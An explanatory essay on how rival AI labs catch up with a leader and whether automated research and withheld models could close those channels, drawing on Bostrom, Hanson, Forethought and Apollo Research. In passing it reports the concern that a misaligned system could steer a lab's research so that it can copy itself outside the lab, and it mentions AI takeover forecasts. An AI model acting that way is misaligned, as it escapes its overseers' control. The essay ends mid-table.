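# Automated AI research inside labs and how rivals catch up

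## How AI labs catch up with one another, and what automated research could change

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leader is the lab that is ahead at a given time, and followers are the labs trying to reach its level. Followers have often caught up within months, partly because the leader's knowledge spreads when researchers change employers, labs publish papers, and outsiders study models that are on sale. Frontier labs now hand parts of their research to AI systems, including models not yet available outside the company. If such systems replace the people who carry a lab's knowledge, how will rivals learn what it knows?

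A follower's lag is the time it needs to reach the leader's current level. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, measures capability by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Chinese labs have not fallen far behind the frontier on this index. Yet Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so something other than money has helped Chinese labs stay close.

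### How a lab makes a frontier model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. The lab first trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text and other material. It then trains the model on examples of good answers, and later on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program scores each attempt and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Researchers call this last method reinforcement learning. Every stage needs compute, the computing power used to train models, run experiments and operate models after training.

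Much of the work in AI research is deciding which experiments to run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design experiments, run them and analyse the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get compute, while research engineers write the code, keep runs from crashing and build datasets. According to Epoch AI, labs spend most of their compute budget on experiments.

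Several products of this work can reach a rival. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that makes a model better, or cheaper to train or run, and it may be short enough to explain in a paragraph. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and do not write down, such as a sense of when a large training run is going wrong. Data, code and model weights are files. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing how the lab made it. A model is called open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights.

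A leader and a follower can use the same method at once, but a chip works in only one data centre at a time. A follower can buy, rent or smuggle chips, but learning from the leader does not give it any more of them. What it learns can help it use its chips more efficiently, for instance by sparing it failed experiments, though Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

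### The usual channels, and theft

A catch-up channel is any way a follower gains knowledge or capability that the leader developed. Four channels are in everyday use, and a fifth involves committing a crime.

Departing staff are the oldest route by which knowledge spreads between labs. Economists have documented "learning by hiring", in which a company acquires technical know-how by recruiting engineers from a firm that already has it, and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) applies the idea to AI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which drew much of its own talent from Google Brain, a research group at Google. A leaked Google memo of 2023, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, said that with researchers leaving regularly for other companies,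 "we can assume they know everything we know". Researchers still move directly between competitors. Fortune (2026) cites figures from Zeki, which tracks AI talent, in which three in five of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), they also take with them judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments.

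People can learn a lab's methods from its papers without having met anyone who works there. A good paper describes what the researchers did and gives evidence that it works, so a reader can rebuild it. But labs decide when to publish. Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to Fortune, and important results can circulate among insiders well before they appear. Buck Shlegeris writes that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. He gives this example in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

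A product release shows rivals that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has done it, the others put a lot of effort into doing it too. The standard example is OpenAI's o1, the first model to reason at length before answering. Buck Shlegeris estimates that OpenAI had kept the work secret for about ten months, apparently while wrongly assuming that other companies knew about it. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of the release. In this case, rivals seem to have learned more from the product than from gossip.

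Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A follower asks the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower gains some of the leader's skill but learns little about the method that produced it. Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing of the ways labs with little compute might keep up.

Rivals can also steal what they cannot obtain lawfully. In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026) said that Chinese companies could use cyber intrusions and insiders, among other means, to obtain models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware designs from American companies. She also warned against attributing Chinese progress to theft alone, since Chinese engineers are themselves inventive.

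### Assistants, replacements and models kept inside

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and web search. An automated researcher is an AI system that does AI research work that skilled people used to do, with little or no human direction. There is a wide range of systems between a coding assistant and an automated researcher. Chan and colleagues describe a range from a system that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole research process. Toner and colleagues do not draw a sharp line between helping researchers and replacing them, because real projects mix the two.

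How much of the research agents do matters a good deal for how knowledge spreads between labs. A researcher whose agent wrote the code and ran the experiment still knows the result and can tell a new employer, but if agents do the whole job and nobody reads the result, no employee can pass it on. Labs are somewhere in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that speed up its research unevenly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that agents left to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from one that people had devised.

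A lab can automate its research without keeping its models inside the company, or do the reverse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". The hold-back period is the time between a lab's first internal use of a model and its release to outsiders. For GPT-4 it was about six months.

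Stix and colleagues see two reasons for labs to wait longer before releasing a model. A model that can do the work of scarce, highly paid researchers may be worth more doing that work than being sold, and competitors cannot exploit a model they cannot use. But competition for customers currently pushes labs to release quickly. Buck Shlegeris expects this pressure to ease if one lab's agents put it well ahead of the others. Releases might then slow down and, in the post's words, "gossip might dry up".

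### One improvement in two labs

An invented example shows which channels depend on which change. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt scores zero. Suppose a lab fixes this by starting the model partway through a correct solution, letting it finish, and moving the starting point back as it improves, until it can solve the whole problem from the beginning. This method cuts the compute for this stage by a third, but it works only if the starting point moves back slowly.

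In a lab of human researchers, someone looks through a list of problems that the model always fails and thinks of a fix. The first three versions collapse. A colleague who saw a similar collapse on another project suggests slowing everything down, and the fourth version works. Two months later, the lab uses the fix in a big training run. By then, perhaps thirty people know what the fix is, and five or six know why the early versions failed.

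If one of the five or six people who understand the remedy takes a job at a rival, the files stay behind, but a few sentences of explanation are enough for the new employer to skip the three failures and have the remedy running in weeks. If nobody left, the rival would learn more slowly. The lab might publish a paper after an embargo. Once the finished model went on sale, rivals would see the jump in its scores on hard mathematics and try to find the cause, without knowing where to look. They could also distil the model's worked solutions, which would give them part of the skill but not the remedy. A thief who copied the code would get the remedy, including its slow schedule, but probably not the reason for that schedule, because it is in a few people's heads.

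Agents could make the same discovery. A manager would ask them to cut the cost of the stage and give them a way to score success. Hundreds of agents would propose fixes, write the code, run small experiments and read one another's results in the lab's internal files. One might try the partial solutions and fail three times, and another might read the record of those failures and slow the schedule. The agents would then merge the change into the lab's code, and the next training run would use it, even though no employee had ever thought about it.

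Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that have already proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. People chose the problem and the scoring rubric. Stix and colleagues consider it plausible that future systems will also merge their own code without waiting for a person.

Automating research limits what labs can learn by hiring rivals' staff more than it limits any other way of catching up. A manager whose agents cut the cost of one stage by a third can tell a new employer about the saving, which is a useful hint, but cannot explain how the agents achieved it. But if employees can read the agents' files or ask an agent to explain them, any of them could learn the method in an afternoon and take it to a rival, so how much leaks depends on who has access. Staff would also still know how to run such a lab, including which problems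 to set, how to score the answers and when to distrust them. Axios observes that companies racing to automate research place extraordinary value on the few people who can direct it.

A lab that relies on agents could still publish what they find, but it would have less reason to because it would have fewer researchers to please. Researchers like to publish, and Zeki's analysts told Fortune that tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to them.

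Product releases and distillation work the same way whether a person or an AI found the remedy. If the lab sells the new model, rivals can still see the jump in scores and train on the model's answers. Both channels are closed only while the lab keeps the model to itself, so how much they matter depends on how long the lab holds it back.

Theft is the exception, because automation could make it more rewarding. Agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which Chan and colleagues count as an advantage for oversight because the work becomes easier to audit than a person's. An intruder would also find in these files the three failures and the reason for the slow schedule, which in the first lab existed only as tacit knowledge. The files would be hard to understand, though. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each automated run at the research organisation Arcadia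 Impact produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and that researchers who went through the logs often came away with wrong impressions. A thief with capable agents might have them read the files. The weights of the automated researcher itself would be even more valuable to steal, since anyone with the compute to run it could use it to do new research.

### The points of dispute

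Some people conclude that automation and secrecy together would close most of the channels through which rivals learn from a leading lab, letting it pull away. Others expect followers to keep up, either through the channels that stay open or by making the same discoveries themselves. The two sides disagree first about how much research AI systems have really taken over from people, because a lab whose staff understand every result can still lose its secrets through them. They also disagree about how much departing staff would know once agents run the experiments, and how much rivals can still learn from papers and published safety documents. They disagree too about how much a released model reveals about how it was made, how long a lab can delay a release, and how far a follower can get with distillation, which means training on another model's answers.

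It is also unclear how much a stolen model, or a stolen archive of agents' records, would help a rival with less compute, and whether espionage could replace the lawful channels if those were no longer available. Followers also learn from shared suppliers, open research and their own experiments, though estimates of how much these sources help differ. Buck Shlegeris guesses that inside information from a frontier lab is currently worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future, and adds that far more progress could happen in two months once research accelerates. A follower that stayed the same number of months behind could then be falling further behind in capability.

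## The argument that automated research closes the channels

The argument that a leading lab will pull away from its rivals combines four premises. They come from different writers, and several of these writers were worried about something other than competition between labs, such as coups or the lack of rules for models that a company never releases. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

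1. Followers have kept up largely because they could learn from the leader's people, papers, products and model outputs.
2. Automated researchers do not resign, publish or talk to friends at other labs, so what they discover stays inside.
3. A lab's best system is worth more as a researcher than as a product, so the lab keeps it, and rivals can neither study it nor train on its answers.
4. Faster research makes each month of lag cost the follower more.

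If all this is right, followers lose their usual ways of learning from the leader just when falling behind becomes most expensive.

### Bostrom on the front-runner

Much of the argument is older than the systems it is about. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world. He argued that the answer depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it, compared with how long rivals need to catch up.

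Imitation works against a front-runner, because rivals can copy what it worked out at its own expense. But Bostrom doubted that this effect keeps growing as the gap widens. A follower that is far behind may be unable to use the leader's latest ideas, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. For instance, a method for coordinating ten thousand automated researchers is no help to a lab that has none.

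Companies also struggle to keep secrets because employees have their own interests, and a competitor can hire or bribe them. Bostrom thought an AI system might avoid this problem, since its parts could all share the system's goals. This is an early version of the claim that automated researchers do not leak, but it assumes they are loyal. Stix and colleagues do not assume this, and they mention that a misaligned system could steer a lab's research towards letting it copy itself outside the lab.

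Bostrom used past technology races to get a rough idea of how long leads last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. In many races, spying and public information helped the side that was behind. Rivals can also discover a secret for themselves. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics found the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

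A lead of a few months could still be enough if progress speeds up. Bostrom imagines a project that starts with human-level AI and needs nine months to reach a crossover point, where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. The project then needs only three more months to build a vastly superhuman system. When it finishes, a rival that started six months later is still three months short of the crossover.

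In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that until the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving about as fast as the project. Paul Christiano agreed in the same discussion that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive lead. Short of that, Christiano wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional." Daniel Kokotajlo later used a model of a leader that hoards its ideas to argue, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that slower progress could also produce such a lead.

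### Learning from the leader

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) described ideas moving freely between labs at the time. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and staff and interns took ideas with them when they changed employers. Bostrom argued that if every lab has the same algorithms, compute and data are the main things that can still separate them. The best current support for the premise that labs have the same algorithms comes from the Chinese labs that, as Epoch AI points out, have stayed fairly close to the leading labs with far less compute.

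Bostrom's paper includes a simple model in which each lab has to find everything itself. In the model, a system needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers working for *y* years finds a given idea with probability 1 − e^(−*rny*) and finds all *k* ideas with probability (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

Suppose one lab's staff would find each idea once, on average, in the time available, and another lab, working separately, has twice the staff. If the system needs one idea, their chances of success are 63% and 86%. If it needs ten, their chances are about 1% and 23%, so the bigger lab is about 23 times as likely to succeed. When labs share their ideas, Bostrom expects a group's chance of adding the last one needed to be roughly proportional to its size.

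Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. It leaves out compute and assumes researchers never get in one another's way. But it explains why followers should fear secrecy and automation together more than either alone. Under secrecy, each lab has to find all ten ideas itself, and the first lab to automate multiplies its researchers.

### Research without researchers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, makes the starkest version of the claim that discoveries will stay inside the lab. It argues that once AI can develop AI, a lab could replace its researchers, potentially leaving only senior leaders with access to its best models. Toner and colleagues describe a similar end point in the fastest of their scenarios, where human involvement in the research and understanding of it both drop towards zero.

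Agents would not press a lab to publish, either, because they have no careers to advance. Bostrom noted that researchers use papers to show their skill to future employers, which matters most to the most capable young ones. Rich followers would also lose a way to catch up, because they could not hire away another lab's agents. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure key researchers away from rivals, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

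It is less certain that research will end up without human researchers. Toner and colleagues also describe slower paths, on which the tasks that AI cannot do hold back all the others, or people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do. On both paths, people remain closely involved in the research and could still take what they learn to another employer.

### Why a lab would keep its best model

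Stix and colleagues give the fullest account of why a lab might hold a model back. Training a model costs a great deal, while answering one more query costs almost nothing, so the leading company can serve a huge market and leave little for the runner-up. The first lab to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, may gain even more. A lab competing to be first may find it sensible to "throttle competitors' access to highly advanced AI systems via the open market". It may also stop sharing information about what its systems can do.

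Stix and colleagues argue that if the lab could use the model to expand from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, its revenue from selling access might soon look small by comparison. They point to a startup, Safe Superintelligence, that already seems to plan this way. The company says it has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, so it will very likely keep every earlier model to itself.

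This reasoning depends heavily on the race having a single winner. If several labs can share the market, a lab that sells nothing gives up the money that pays for its chips and loses customers to its competitors. But whether or not labs share the market, a lab can also hold a model back for safety reasons. Forethought expects labs not to release their most powerful capabilities, such as advanced hacking, and to share less dangerous ones only after a delay.

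A released model could do research for anyone who pays for it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without paying to develop the two models before it. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically. The follower would take the lead only if OpenAI released GPT-8 promptly. Otherwise, OpenAI could already have GPT-9 by the time anyone else got access to GPT-8.

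A reply to Whitfill suggests that labs will use their best agents internally and sell much weaker or narrower ones, which would let them keep some of their revenue. *Model access for third parties* ranks five ways outsiders might lose access to the best models, with complete non-release as the worst and delayed release second.

### What a month of lag would cost

Forethought's report cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, one of its authors. He gives a 40% chance that software improvements alone will bring at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. At that pace, nine times the recent rate, a four-month lead would be as large as the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

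Toner and colleagues report that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off but broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration was possible. The report warns of "major strategic surprise", in which research speeds up enormously in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. Faster research could also widen the gap between the best public systems and the best internal ones. The main worry is that governments and the public would be unprepared. Rival labs might be harder to surprise, since they are automating the same work and know what to look for.

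An early lead does not always grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates competition between two economies under thousands of assumptions. In some simulations, the spread of technology and the slow adjustment of capital wore down the early lead, while in others feedback passed a threshold and a modest lead compounded into dominance.

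In Sytsma's model, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was enough to produce this second outcome but not necessary. Wide use of AI could also entrench a lead, because it produced data for improving the technology and income for buying hardware. A lab that uses its best model only internally gives up some of that data and income, so it has to rely more on faster research.

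### Which premises the conclusion needs

Automating research limits what rivals can learn from a lab's staff and papers, and withholding the model cuts them off from the product and its outputs. A lab can close all four lawful channels only by doing both.

Even then, the leader might not pull away. Two labs with equal resources that learned nothing from each other would make discoveries at about the same rate, and the one behind would stay about the same number of months behind. Its lag would grow only if it had been using the leader's discoveries to make up for having fewer researchers or less compute, so the argument depends on its premise about how followers have kept up. Even a constant lag covers more progress when research is faster, so the premise about how much a lag matters does not depend on closed channels.

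The argument depends most on the premise that labs will hold back their best models. If the leader sold its automated researcher immediately, followers could get much of the speed-up by buying it, and it would matter less that the agents never resign. The argument depends less on the premise that discoveries stay inside the lab, as the case of a lab that keeps some of its people shows.

Suppose a lab automates most of its research but keeps 300 people who understand all of it. One person who leaves could pass on a method that takes a paragraph to explain. If each of the 300 had a 5% chance of joining a rival in a given year, independently of the others, about 15 would do so, and the chance that nobody did would be about one in five million. With ten such people, the chance that at least one joined a rival would be about 40%, and with three it would be 14%.

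The 5% figure is invented. A lab with few insiders could also pay each of them more to stay, though rivals would also offer each of them more. Still, a short secret is almost as likely to leak from 300 people as from 3,000, but limiting it to a handful might protect it. Stix and colleagues think a lab might give access to its best model only to a few leaders, or even only to other AI systems.

With 300 informed people, the argument holds only as a claim about time. People who leave know the lab's methods as of their last day, and a rival needs months to put them to use. If research has become nine times as fast, three-month-old knowledge is as out of date as 27-month-old knowledge used to be. Followers would still learn the leader's methods, but often too late to catch up. The exception is someone who leaves and can explain how to build the automated researcher itself. A rival with enough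 compute could then speed up its own research, and its lag in months might stop growing.

Even if only three people in a lab understand its research, outsiders could still learn its secrets. An intruder could take its code and logs, and another lab's agents, working on the same problem with similar tools, might find the same method, as the academics did with public-key cryptography. Automation alone implies only that fewer employees could tell a rival what the lab knows.

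Forethought acknowledges some of this in a footnote on why the number of frontier developers might grow. Thieves may try harder to steal model weights as models improve, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, suggests that a lab can get close to the frontier with relatively little compute. The footnote also cites Epoch AI data showing that the most expensive models to train came from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty since. Overall, Forethought considers these reasons weaker than its reasons to expect fewer developers.

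## The arguments that rivals will keep up anyway

People who doubt that one lab will pull away have different reasons. Some think knowledge will spread even if a lab tries to contain it. Others think secrets have always mattered much less than chips, that AI systems do not yet do the kind of research worth hiding, or that rivals who lose legal ways to get knowledge will steal it. These views do not fit together well. For instance, if secrets matter little, rivals have little reason to steal them.

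### Hanson on sharing and trade

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the exchange as a book. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability", and by fast he meant weeks or hours. Hanson mostly disputed that the increase would be local.

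Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which believes it has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to use them privately until it can take over one industry after another. Hanson advised investors to be sceptical, because companies get most of their tools from the rest of the economy and rarely gain by making everything themselves. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to make its own research more productive. The ideas eventually spread to everyone, and the laboratory did not take over any industry.

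Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI projects could use one another's work. Yudkowsky thought their designs would differ too much. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on a common one, after which their makers can trade parts and copy improvements. Projects that took part in this trade would benefit from the whole field's work, which would give them an advantage over any project that kept to itself. He asked Yudkowsky why an innovation that one AI discovered would not soon reach the others.

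AI labs have come to share common designs, as Hanson expected. They build their language models on variants of the transformer, an architecture Google researchers published in 2017, and one lab can train its model on the answers of another lab's model.

Hanson also considered what lets the best firm in a market get far ahead of the second best. Leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, but it widens when quality depends on a few big choices rather than many small ones. He expects intelligence to come from many small things. According to AI Impacts, examples of big innovations could change his view.

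Reasoning models look like such an example. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Machine Heart (机器之心), gives the scores of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, although the three were almost equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning. Most of this large gain therefore came from a new way of training. Yet rivals soon had reasoning models too, so even a big innovation can spread quickly, at least when the leader sells the result.

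Hanson has kept to his position. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him later saying that "innovations are typically tiny compared to the world economy". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They say the knowledge needed to build capable models is already so widespread that attempts to contain it are unlikely to work.

Labs have even begun to publish figures they used to guard. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own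 loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Rivals learn much less from a loss curve than from a method. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A competitor can tell from the same data when progress sped up, but still has to guess why.

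Hanson's argument also relies on trade being worth more than secrecy. Labs sell access to their models but do not sell their training methods, and a lab that can multiply its own researchers needs outside researchers less. Once a project passes Bostrom's crossover point, after which it mostly improves itself, it loses little by keeping its methods secret. Hanson's argument is therefore good before that point but much weaker afterwards.

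People also dispute whether followers can copy fast enough if AI systems do the leader's research. Gossip, job changes and the study of a rival's products happen at a human pace, so they might fall behind. But followers will have agents too. Working from clues is usually easier than starting from nothing, and it is hard to see why AI should speed up invention but not imitation. Much depends on whether the follower's agents are good enough to do the copying.

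### Chips and money

Another argument is that followers never needed the leader's secrets very much, because compute and money decide who is at the frontier. Some laws, and some plans for slowing AI down, are based on the same assumption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both identify frontier models by the compute used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster big enough to use them.

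Automation makes this view more attractive in one respect. Agents run on chips, so labs can now use compute to run researchers as well as experiments. A rival with as many chips as the leader could run about as many automated researchers and might rediscover whatever the leader was hiding, while a rival with few chips could do little with the secret even if it had it.

Small rivals are also at a disadvantage because many algorithmic insights help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026) explains this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with an invented example, in which a method makes training 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰. A rival that heard about the method and tested it in a small run could easily conclude that it was hardly worth using.

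Chinese labs have stayed fairly close to the frontier with a fraction of the money, which counts against this view. Kaplan's article strengthens the objection, though it also contains a partial defence of the view.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

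The claim about algorithms seriously weakens the idea that secrets were never the main barrier. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months if they ran at 40% of their peak speed. Far more companies can buy or rent that many chips than can make a frontier model, so a lack of hardware for the final training run cannot fully explain why the others can't make one.

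OpenAI's models show the same pattern. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4.5, the company's largest model when it came out, was better than o3 at predicting text. Yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's index, twelve points below o3. The method OpenAI used for o3 raised the score more than GPT-4.5's extra scale did.

Kaplan's claim about compute supports a modified version of the position, in which compute matters less for training the final model and more for finding out how to train it. A lab with ten times as many chips can test many more ideas, so the leader's secrets are largely discoveries that its compute made possible. This would explain why rich labs tend to lead. Their secrets still matter, however. If a method takes thousands of experiments to find but only a modest training run to use, a follower has a strong reason to copy it and skip the experiments.

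Secrecy would therefore matter more if Kaplan is right than if Plan A's assumptions hold. backslashN worried that the low training figures undermine plans that depend on monitoring large clusters, and another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes. A third, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers only "most" of the year's models, so Anthropic's strongest ones could have used more.

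The sources of algorithmic progress also matter. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the proportions at the frontier may be quite different.

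If they are similar, the view that compute and money determine who keeps up regains some plausibility. A departing employee can explain how a lab filters its data but cannot reproduce the dataset from memory, though a rich rival can buy, collect or generate its own. On this view, Google or Meta should be able to keep up with a secretive leader for as long as they match its spending, and labs with few chips should fall behind even if the leader publishes everything.

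### Whether AI does the research that matters

Other sceptics think the question is premature because people still come up with the important ideas. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, imagines a lab with 1,000 research and engineering staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains within the current approach and 200 investigate new approaches. AI models can already do much of the coding for both groups, but when asked for interesting hypotheses or a research agenda, they often "fall down altogether".

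The essay also describes how a researcher with a good idea spends months refining it, recruits colleagues and persuades managers to give it compute. Agents could run the experiments, but deciding who gets the compute would still involve arguments and office politics. This helps followers, who can hire the people who took part in those arguments.

If agents only made existing work go faster, a follower six months behind would face a larger handicap, but not a hopeless one. The essay cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that human-led research lets a lab do four times as much with the same compute each year. At that rate, the follower needs about twice the leader's compute for the same result. Agents might raise the yearly gain to eight times, or only to 4.8, and the follower would then need 2.8 or 2.2 times as much compute. If ten times as many researchers brought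 ten times the progress, it would need more than six times as much, but the essay describes this as unlikely.

The essay still predicts that automation will give labs the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers within a couple of years. Some later commentators are more doubtful. In Lambert's (2026) interview *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said that the data OpenAI and Anthropic had published was not very strong evidence that full automation was close. He thought the most striking figure was that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on the coding agent Codex every month. But the figure might exaggerate the change, because it may leave out researchers' earlier use of ChatGPT.

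The interviewer, Nathan Lambert, suspects that part of the alarm is cultural. In a separate essay, *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he argues that San Francisco's competitive AI scene amplifies any concern about AI, and that anxious employees grow more anxious when they see thousands of agents working fairly productively. Owen and Bye's finding that agents are still poor at inventing training methods also supports the sceptics.

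Since then, however, prominent forecasters have come to expect faster change. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the revisions that followed a METR report in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. In 2014 Christiano said that a decisive lead for one project would depend on very fast change, which he now predicts.

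Changed forecasts do not show that agents are choosing research directions, and Denain may still be right about the published data. Even if he is, calling the question premature is only a claim about timing. It would mean that followers have more time to learn from the leader's staff, but it does not help predict what will happen when agents start having the ideas.

### Theft in two forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted much of the argument that lawful channels are closing. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he observed that leading labs had mostly stopped publishing their methods, and he expected their approaches to diverge. He still thought China could stay in the race, because the labs' security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal what they needed.

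Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect algorithmic secrets immediately, because he believed researchers were already working out the methods that would lead to artificial general intelligence. A rival without those methods might need ten times as much compute or more to match a lab that had them. He expected model weights to become more valuable to steal later, once a model could do AI research itself, because a thief could then run many copies of it to rapidly accelerate its own research. He predicted that without drastically better security, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or by about the middle of 2026.

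In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, the fictional American company OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-2 to triple the speed of its algorithmic progress. OpenBrain does not release the model, but in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, uses the model for its own research.

In the scenario, the theft helps DeepCent but does not give it the lead. OpenBrain has far more compute, and within about a month new breakthroughs produce Agent-3, so the stolen model is soon out of date. The American government also steps in to improve OpenBrain's security. DeepCent was roughly six months behind before the theft and is about two months behind by the autumn, but research is so fast by then that two months is still a substantial gap.

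Aschenbrenner's deadline has passed, and an important method did reach Chinese labs before then. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months later. But o1's release is enough to explain how quickly DeepSeek followed, without any theft. The episode fits Hanson's argument better than Aschenbrenner's, but it does not refute Aschenbrenner, since the theft of an idea may leave no trace that outsiders can see.

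The theft of model weights in *AI 2027* is still two months away. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and 机器之心 reports that the company will use the time to work on the security of model weights, among other things.

Kaplan's article gives both forecasts some support. If algorithms have dominated recent progress, Aschenbrenner was right to worry about the methods as well as the weights. And if research needs compute above all, a thief who took an automated researcher would still be short of chips for its experiments, much as DeepCent is in the scenario.

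### What each position predicts

The table sets these four positions beside the argument that automation and secrecy will close the channels.

| Position | What should happen to the lag | The fact that would damage it most |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and secrecy close the channels | It grows for followers that relied on the leader's discoveries. Even a constant lag covers more progress. | Followers soon match a major advance that a lab's agents made and the lab kept entirely to itself. |
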